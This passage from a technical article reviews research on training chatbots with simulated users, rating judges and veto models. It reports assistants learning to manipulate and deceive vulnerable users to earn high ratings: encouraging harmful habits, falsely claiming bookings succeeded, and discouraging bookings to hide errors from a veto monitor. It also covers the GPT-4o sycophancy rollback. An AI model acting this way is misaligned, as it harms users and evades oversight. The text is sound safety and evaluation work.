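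Selection can also increase a small group's influence. Suppose a team keeps the top 6.25% of conversations as good examples, and the assistant has learned to get top ratings from the vulnerable 2% of users. Those users then supply 32% of the good examples.

The assistant could learn the harmful behaviour without reading that a user was easily persuaded. In follow-up experiments where half the users were vulnerable, the researchers changed the clues that distinguished the two groups. When the only clue was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, the assistant learned the behaviour even faster. In the version published in 2025, Williams and colleagues also report conditions in which the two groups' opening messages were hard to tell apart or identical. When the assistant had a second turn to work out which kind of user it had, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations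 with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with other users. Making vulnerable users harder to identify thus protected some of them but exposed other users to harm.

Harm concentrated in a few users barely changes an average over all users. Suppose an AI judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations, and training makes the assistant behave harmfully with every vulnerable user. If the judge catches all of those cases, the share of flagged conversations rises only from 5% to 6.9%. A random sample of 200 conversations has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the team would probably miss the change. In a separate sample of 50 conversations with vulnerable users, the number flagged would jump from 2 or 3 to 50. Average satisfaction wouldn't reveal the harm either, because the vulnerable users are pleased.

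Standard benchmarks missed the problem too. Williams and colleagues tested the therapy chatbots on two benchmarks for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and on one for toxic language. Lower scores are better:

| Therapy chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| All users vulnerable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
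| 2% of users vulnerable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Trained with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

When 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot scored slightly better on the benchmark than it had before training. The benchmark questions contain no clues that the user is vulnerable, so they don't trigger the harmful behaviour. In the comments on the blog post, one of the researchers guessed that adding such clues would make the scores much worse.

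### What the mitigations achieved

The last row of the table comes from the first mitigation, continued safety training. In each round, the researchers mixed in examples from one of two public datasets of human safety preferences, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they reduced harmful behaviour only slightly in some environments and did little in therapy-talk. But they improved the benchmark scores, so a team relying on those scores would have believed that the chatbot had become safer.

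The second mitigation was a veto by GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers tried in five forms:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour
- a longer list of principles
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto above 2
- the general instruction, with vetoed conversations added to the bad examples instead of discarded
- the harm score combined with these extra bad examples

The limit of 2 was strict, because it was roughly the level of harm in therapy-talk before any training. The veto often reduced harm, but none of the five forms was clearly best. Using the harm score and adding bad examples each had some advantage, but the combination didn't add the two together. The results differed by environment:

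| Environment | Result of the veto |
|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Some reduction in harm; the veto model recognised most harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned to encourage harmful habits |
| Political-questions | No drastic reduction, although the veto model removed much of the harmful behaviour from the training data |
| Booking-assistance | Small reduction; the assistant stopped claiming success and discouraged customers from booking instead |
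| Action-advice | Less harm, but no drastic reduction; the veto model missed much of the subtle encouragement |

The change in booking-assistance made the problem harder to detect. A customer who is falsely told that a booking succeeded will eventually find out, but if a customer mentions a small doubt about an event and the assistant persuades them not to go, they may never learn that the booking system failed.

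In this environment, the veto model's input included the error, and its instructions explained that the customer couldn't see it and that hiding errors was deceptive. Giving a veto model more information than the user has is necessary in cases like this, but it wasn't enough here.

GPT-4o-mini, given different instructions, also measured most of the harm in these experiments. If it misses some kinds of manipulation both when vetoing and when measuring harm, the veto was even less effective than the results suggest.

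### Why harmful behaviour gets past a veto

A veto removes some highly rated replies but leaves the ratings of the others unchanged. Suppose that after a failed booking, simulated customers give an honest reply a 3, a reply that discourages them from booking a 6, and a false claim of success a 9. At first, 90% of the assistant's replies are honest and the other two kinds make up 5% each. By the formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies each starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, training with $\beta=1$ would lead to these shares:

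| Reply | Rating | Before training | Without a veto | If a veto eliminated false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3 | 90% | 4% | 47% |
| Discouraging | 6 | 5% | 5% | 53% |
| False claim | 9 | 5% | 91% | 0% |

The veto makes honest replies much more common, but turns a rare form of manipulation into the most common reply. Training favours any behaviour the veto model misses, as long as users rate it above honest replies. In a talk on the study, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole. If the team trains a detector for the discouraging replies, something subtler may replace them.

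This explains booking-assistance and probably action-advice, but not therapy-talk, where the veto model recognised most of the harmful conversations. The blog post proposes that the assistant learned from the mild cases that passed. If users rate a reply that gently excuses their habit above one that questions it, and both are harmless enough to pass, training still teaches the assistant that approval earns higher ratings. The assistant can then go further in that direction than any of its training examples. During training, the share of therapy-talk conversations that the veto model rejected rose to almost 100%.

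A team could use the share of conversations that the veto model rejects as a warning sign. If it rejects 5% in the first round and 40% in the tenth, the assistant is getting worse even though the remaining training data looks clean, and the team should stop and go back to an earlier version. This only works for harm that the veto model can detect. The team could also use the veto model to block replies to real users, but an assistant whose replies are mostly blocked isn't much use.

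### Better vetoes and other remedies

The most obvious improvement is to replace GPT-4o-mini, which was small even in 2024, with a stronger, current veto model, which would probably detect more of the discouraging replies. But size alone may not make a judge hard to exploit. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which concerns reward judges rather than simulated users, larger judges were often more vulnerable, and retraining a judge on its failures made it more robust. A stronger veto model also wouldn't fix the problem in therapy-talk unless it rejected mild approval too.

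Retraining the veto model during the run would address new forms of manipulation as they appear, much as retraining the discriminator helped UserLM-2.0. The team would need examples that the current veto model misses, so people would have to read highly rated conversations that it let through. The method can fail if the manipulation becomes too subtle for these readers to notice as well.

Changing the rating removes the incentive itself. In the restaurant example, the simulator could tell the customer that no table was booked before asking for a rating. The false claim might then get a 1 instead of a 9, and an honest reply would score higher without any veto. Williams and colleagues didn't test this. The approach suits cases where the user soon learns the truth, but in therapy-talk the harm might take months to appear, and the simulator would have to predict it realistically.

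Checks by user group are easier with simulated users than with real ones, because the team writes the profiles. It can run the same opening message with two profiles that differ in one trait and compare the replies. Williams and colleagues did this to illustrate their results, and the assistant gave one version of a user sound advice about anger but encouraged the anger in the other. A team that compares only trusting and independent users would miss a pattern based on an arbitrary trait, such as the one in the experiment with favourite colours. The team could also look for traits that are unusually common among the vetoed conversations, but this again depends on what the veto model detects.

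An audience member at Carroll's talk suggested training a model to identify vulnerable users and excluding those users from training. Carroll thought the idea was interesting but had no results on it. In a simulation, the team could keep these users' conversations and replace their ratings with those of a judge who considers their long-term interests. Removing the conversations would leave the assistant with no practice in helping the people most at risk.

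### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had a related problem with real users. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, its account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. The behaviour was also widespread enough to notice within days, unlike harm aimed at 2% of users.

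OpenAI's failure to catch the sycophancy before release is closer to the simulated case. The update did well on automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' approval. It has since promised to let such concerns block a release even when the measurements look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training.

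## Testing the trained model on other simulators and on people

A team can cut the wrong labels in its simulated preferences from 28% to 16% and still get an assistant that is no better for users. The filter may have removed mostly random errors, which do little harm, and left in a bias that the assistant then learns. A rising training reward isn't good evidence of improvement either, since it comes from the same simulator or judge whose mistakes are in question. Cleaner data also did not fix the therapy chatbot of Williams and colleagues.

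To find out whether fewer errors reach users, the team has to test the assistant itself, because measuring the simulator more carefully doesn't answer that question. Suh and colleagues compared their simulators' messages with real users' messages on nine measures, then evaluated the resulting assistants. Simulators that matched people in message length, meaning and when they ended the conversation tended to produce better assistants. Matching people's word length or capitalisation made no clear difference.

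### One assistant, several simulated users

Suh and colleagues started their main training runs from the same 3-billion-parameter assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with the same judges, scoring rubric and training method. Only the simulated user changed. The main comparison used four simulators, all built on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

- The basic role-player received a description of the user's goal and wrote all of the user's messages.
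- The second role-player started from a real person's opening message and wrote the rest.
- The third did the same but also received a random personality, such as an impatient user or a careless typist.
- The fine-tuned simulator had learned from real users' messages in WildChat, and it also started from a real opening message.

The first test was WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations that the WildChat release leaves out. The assistant reads a conversation up to the user's last message and writes the next reply. Each conversation has its own checklist, with about 11 items on average, and three models vote on whether the reply satisfies each item. None of the three supplied rewards during training. An assistant wins a conversation if its reply satisfies more items than its opponent's, and a tie counts as half a win.

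| Simulator used in training | Checklist items satisfied | Win rate against the starting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% ± 2.7 |
| Role-player with real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% ± 2.7 |
| Role-player with personalities | 57.7% | 61.3% ± 2.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% ± 2.6 |

Using real opening messages closed more than a third of the gap between the basic role-player and the fine-tuned simulator, and it takes almost no extra work if a team has chat logs. A bigger role-player did not help significantly. When the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 played users with personalities, the assistant satisfied 59.2% of the items. It did at least as well with a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter simulator (60.7%) and reached 64.8% with a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter one.

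The improvement was mostly in how the assistant dealt with users. Training with the fine-tuned simulator instead of the basic role-player produced the largest gains in creative writing (12.9 points), role-playing and editing, and no significant gain in maths or coding. The resulting assistant was also no better than the starting assistant at numerical accuracy or correct code, so better scores on WildBench don't mean that users would get fewer wrong calculations.

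Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulated user, by having it write single replies to real logged conversations, which the usual judges scored. It satisfied 61.0% of the checklist items, almost the same as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator and more than any assistant trained with a role-player. WildBench favours this method because the test has the same form as the training. Even so, a team has little reason to use a simulator that can't beat this cheaper method.

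### Swapping the simulated user after training

An assistant may do well with its training simulator only because it has learned that simulator's habits. To check for this, Suh and colleagues had each assistant talk to all four training simulators and to a held-out one, which they had fine-tuned on WildChat conversations that the first one was not trained on, most of them with newer ChatGPT models. The table shows the average judge score, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The 95% intervals are ±0.4 points or narrower.

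| Simulated user in the test | Starting assistant | Trained with basic role-player | Trained with real openings | Trained with personalities | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| With real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| With personalities | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
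| Held-out simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because some simulated users are easier to please than others. The same starting assistant scored 68.5 with the basic role-player and 60.9 with the fine-tuned simulator. The second column falls from 88.5 to 73.0 partly because the later users are harder to please, so overfitting can't account for the whole 15.5-point drop.

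Within a row, only the assistant changes. The assistant trained with the basic role-player was 0.2 points behind the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator when the basic role-player acted as the user, and 9.8 points behind when the held-out simulator did. A team that tested this assistant only with the basic role-player would have thought the two assistants were equally good. The gaps are only roughly comparable between rows, since scores near the top of the scale leave less room for a difference.

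The held-out simulator was not fully independent. It shared a base model with the others, and both fine-tuned simulators were trained on data from users of the same website. This overlap gave the assistant trained with the first simulator an advantage when tested with the second, but it can't explain why that assistant also scored highest with all three role-players, none of which it had encountered in training.

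With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, the assistant trained on it increased its lead over the one trained with real openings as conversations got longer, whereas the lead stayed about the same with the role-player as the user. A test with one or two turns could therefore miss much of the problem.

### What people preferred

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person chose a topic for a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement, and answered a few questions about it. They worked on the text for at least five turns with two unnamed assistants, drawn from three candidates. At every turn, the two replies appeared side by side in random positions. The person picked one and explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants, which gave at least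 450 choices per pair.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned simulator vs starting assistant | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Fine-tuned simulator vs basic role-player | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |
| Basic role-player vs starting assistant | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |

Training with the fine-tuned simulator clearly helped. Training with the basic role-player had no detectable effect, though the interval runs from a loss of 3 or 4 points to a gain of 5. The assistants trained with the two improved role-players had done better on WildBench, but people did not try them, so the study doesn't show that every role-player is useless for training.

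These results also show a weakness in the test with the held-out simulator. The basic role-player's assistant scored 12 points higher than the starting assistant in that test, but people had no clear preference between the two. One likely reason is that the test's scores came from the same two judges that had supplied the training reward. Changing the simulated user can't expose habits that work only on the judges. On WildBench, which used separate judges, the same assistant's advantage was small. The difference in tasks may also explain part of the discrepancy, since people did only writing tasks.

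The design of the user study probably makes long-term differences harder to see. Both assistants continued from whichever reply the person chose, so neither guided a whole conversation. If one assistant asks a useful question early, the other also benefits from the answer. Giving each person a separate conversation with each assistant would avoid this, but people would find the two harder to compare.

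The assistants in the study had only 3 billion parameters, and all the conversations were in English. A larger assistant might gain less from the training, or it might be better at exploiting the simulator. Suh and colleagues also trained only one assistant of this size with each simulator, so the intervals account for chance differences between participants but not between training runs. The simulators ranked in the same order on WildBench when Suh and colleagues started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which makes it less likely that the ranking was due to a lucky run.

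The experiment is good evidence that the choice of simulator affects real users. No run used an uncertainty filter or penalty, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether discarding doubtful judgements affects them too.

### Changing the source of the reward as well

In October 2026, Naous and colleagues published an experiment that varied the simulated user and the source of the reward. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter assistants with three simulators based on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3: a role-player, one fine-tuned only to write messages, and one fine-tuned to write messages and rate each reply. The reward came from either the simulator's ratings or an external 14-billion-parameter judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro then graded the assistants on WildBench.

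| Simulated user | Source of reward | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | – | 28.8% ± 0.2 |
| Role-player | External judge | 39.8% ± 0.7 |
| Role-player | Its own ratings | 40.5% ± 0.2 |
| Fine-tuned, messages only | External judge | 40.6% ± 0.2 |
| Fine-tuned with ratings | External judge | 41.1% ± 1.0 |
| Fine-tuned with ratings | Its own ratings | 41.4% ± 0.6 |

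Each of the five combinations improved the assistant by 11 to 13 points, and they differed from one another by less than 2. The ± figures are standard deviations over three sets of replies from the same trained assistant, so they don't include variation between training runs or from the choice of test conversations. Suh and colleagues put the standard error from the choice of conversations at 0.9 points for an assistant of the same size. The order of the five combinations is therefore uncertain.

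Changing the judge had a much larger effect. Replacing the 14-billion-parameter judge with a 3-billion-parameter one lowered the results to 32.5% with the role-player and 34.8% with the fine-tuned simulator that gives ratings. A team using an external judge may therefore gain more by improving a weak judge than by improving the simulated user. Judge size doesn't fully explain the drop, though, because the 4-billion-parameter simulators' own ratings worked as well as the large judge's.

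When each simulator supplied its own reward, the resulting assistants differed by only 0.9 points. This is surprising, because the fine-tuned simulator with ratings was clearly more realistic than the role-player. Its ratings correlated at 0.38 with people's ratings, compared with 0.24 for the role-player. On turns where real users had criticised the assistant, the fine-tuned simulator also criticised it 55% of the time, compared with 42% for the role-player.

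Naous and colleagues describe their results as consistent with those of Suh and colleagues, but the effects match only in direction and differ in size. With a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and an external judge, replacing a role-player with a fine-tuned simulator gained 5.1 points in Suh and colleagues' study (when both started from real opening messages) and 0.8 points in Naous and colleagues' study. Conversation length may explain part of the difference. Naous and colleagues' simulators wrote at most two messages after the real opening, while Suh and colleagues' wrote up to four, so an unrealistic simulator had less opportunity to harm training.

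Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the hidden notes and ratings from which the simulator learned, and it later graded the assistants. The simulator may have passed Gemini's preferences on to the assistant, which could account for some or all of the assistant's small lead. Testing with a different grader, a held-out simulator or real users would have been stricter, but the paper reports no such tests.

### Filtered and unfiltered training, tested on people

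No known study has tested language-model assistants on real people to compare filtered with unfiltered simulated-user training. The closest comparisons, from 2018, used much simpler systems that book cinema tickets by choosing from a fixed set of actions, such as asking for the date.

In *Discriminative Deep Dyna-Q*, Su, Li and colleagues (2018) used a small neural network as the simulated user. It predicted the user's next action, the reward and whether the conversation would end. A discriminator estimated the probability that each simulated conversation was real, and the filter kept only those between 0.45 and 0.55, which the discriminator couldn't distinguish from real ones. People then tried to book tickets with an agent trained on filtered simulated conversations, one trained on unfiltered ones or one trained without any, not knowing which they had. They succeeded significantly more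 often with the agent trained on filtered conversations.

However, the "real" conversations during this training came from a rule-based program that played the user. The filter therefore selected conversations that resembled the program's, and people took part only in the final test.

The benefit also depended on the amount of simulated data and on when training stopped. The table shows success rates with the rule-based user, each from 150 test conversations over three training runs:

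| Simulated per real conversation | Filter | Epoch 100 | Epoch 200 | Epoch 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | 54.7% | 71.3% | 80.7% |
| 4 | Trained discriminator | 74.7% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| 9 | None | 57.3% | 55.3% | 48.0% |
| 9 | Trained discriminator | 63.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| 9 | Discriminator never trained | 71.3% | 84.0% | 74.0% |

With four simulated conversations per real one, the filtered agent was 20 points ahead at epoch 100 and 9 points behind at epoch 300, though the 9-point difference could be due to chance. People tested the epoch-100 agents. In a second human test, of agents trained on progressively harder tasks, the filtered agents also did better at epoch 200, so the benefit wasn't limited to the early stage.

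The last row casts doubt on the explanation. An untrained discriminator can't identify realistic conversations, yet this version did better than the trained filter at all three points. Either random differences between runs were large, or something other than filtering for realism helped the agent.

*Switch-based Active Deep Dyna-Q* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports another blind test on the same task. The system scored the quality of simulated conversations and went back to the "real" user when the score fell too low. It also gave the agent more practice on the kinds of requests where it often failed. People again did better with this agent than with the unfiltered one. In simulation, the agent did worse with the quality check alone than with both, especially early in training. Wu and colleagues didn't test that version with people, so the human result can't show how much the check contributed.

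In another comparison, the agents had equal numbers of training conversations, counting both simulated and real ones. The unfiltered agent did worse than one trained only on the rule-based user, but the agent with the quality check did not.

Both papers report results for an unfiltered agent trained in nearly the same way, with nine simulated conversations for each real one. After 300 epochs, its success rate was 48% in the first paper and 37% in the second. A safeguard that appears to add 10 points in one comparison may therefore have had no effect.

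### An acceptance test

These studies suggest a test that a team could run before it relies on a safeguard. Suppose a filter keeps 5,000 of 10,000 simulated preferences. Comparing the assistant before and after filtered training would show only whether training helped. To isolate the filter, the team needs several runs with the same starting assistant and settings:

| Training data | What the filtered run's result against it shows |
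|---|---|
| All 10,000 preferences | Whether filtering beats using everything |
| 5,000 chosen at random | Whether the filter chooses better than chance |
| Real logged conversations, without a simulated user | Whether the simulator is worth its cost |

If every run makes the same number of updates, the filtered run sees each preference twice as often as the run with all 10,000. The run on a random half avoids this problem because it matches the filtered run in both data and computing. For an uncertainty penalty, the right comparison is the same ensemble with the penalty set to zero. Without that run, the team can't tell whether an improvement came from the penalty or only from the extra raters.

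Each condition needs at least three training runs with different random seeds because the 2018 results varied so much. If that is too expensive, the team can repeat only the filtered and random-half runs.

The team then tests all the assistants with a held-out simulator, preferably one from a different developer that was trained on different users. Each assistant should start from the same opening messages, and scores should be compared only within the same simulator. The judges should be models that neither supplied the training reward nor labelled the simulator's training data. Before training, the team should also list the bad behaviours the simulator is known to favour, such as padding or false claims of success. It should then count how often each assistant shows them, because an overall score can rise while one of these behaviours becomes more common.

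People then compare the best assistants in a blind test. Filtering will probably have a smaller effect than replacing the whole simulator, which moved the win rate by 7 or 8 points in the study by Suh and colleagues. Their margin of error was about 4 points with about 90 people per pair of assistants, and halving it would take about 360. The team should also check facts and completed tasks directly.

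Breaking results down by user group can change the decision. Suppose 90% of users prefer the filtered assistant 60% of the time, while the other 10% prefer it only 40% of the time. The overall win rate is 58%, which looks like a clear success. A study of 90 people would include about nine from the smaller group, too few to reveal the problem. The team therefore needs extra participants from the groups whose preferences the filter discards most often.

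The team should decide what counts as passing before seeing the results. One reasonable standard is that the filtered assistant shows fewer of the listed faults than the one trained on the random half, that people like it at least as much, and that no group gets clearly worse service. The team should also define "at least as much" with a number, for example a win rate whose interval stays above 47%.

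### When to stop training

Suh and colleagues checked each assistant every 20 steps and kept the version whose reward had just levelled off. A second score from an outside simulator and separate judges can reveal overoptimization that this reward can't, because the reward came from the simulator and judges used in training.

Let $R_t$ be the training reward at step $t$ and $S_t$ the outside score. If $t^*$ is the step with the best outside score so far, the team could stop when two checks in a row satisfy

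$$R_t>R_{t^*}\quad\text{and}\quad S_{t^*}-S_t>m$$

The margin $m$ prevents random variation from stopping the run. If the team uses the same $n$ opening messages at each check, and the change in score per conversation has a standard deviation of $s$, a suitable margin is $1.96\,s/\sqrt n$. With 1,000 conversations and a standard deviation of 20 points, this is about 1.2 points.

For example, a run might produce these scores:

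| Step | Training reward | Outside score | Drop from best outside score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 72 | 66.0 | – |
| 120 | 79 | 70.5 | – |
| 180 | 83 | 72.0 | – |
| 240 | 86 | 70.3 | 1.7 |
| 300 | 88 | 68.9 | 3.1 |

The team would stop at step 300 and go back to the version from step 180. With this rule, *LOGIGEN* could have stopped its low-temperature run soon after the agent's score with GPT-4.1 began to fall.

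The rule is a suggestion that still needs testing. Using two checks is a compromise, because waiting for a third would reduce false alarms but take more computing.

An outside simulator used to decide when to stop training is no longer a fair final test, because the chosen version of the model may do particularly well on that simulator. The acceptance test therefore needs another held-out simulator and new opening messages.

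Because an average score can miss harm to a few vulnerable users, the team could also run a separate set of conversations with such users at every check and have people read some of them. If harmful replies become more common in these conversations, the team should stop the run even if both scores are still rising.
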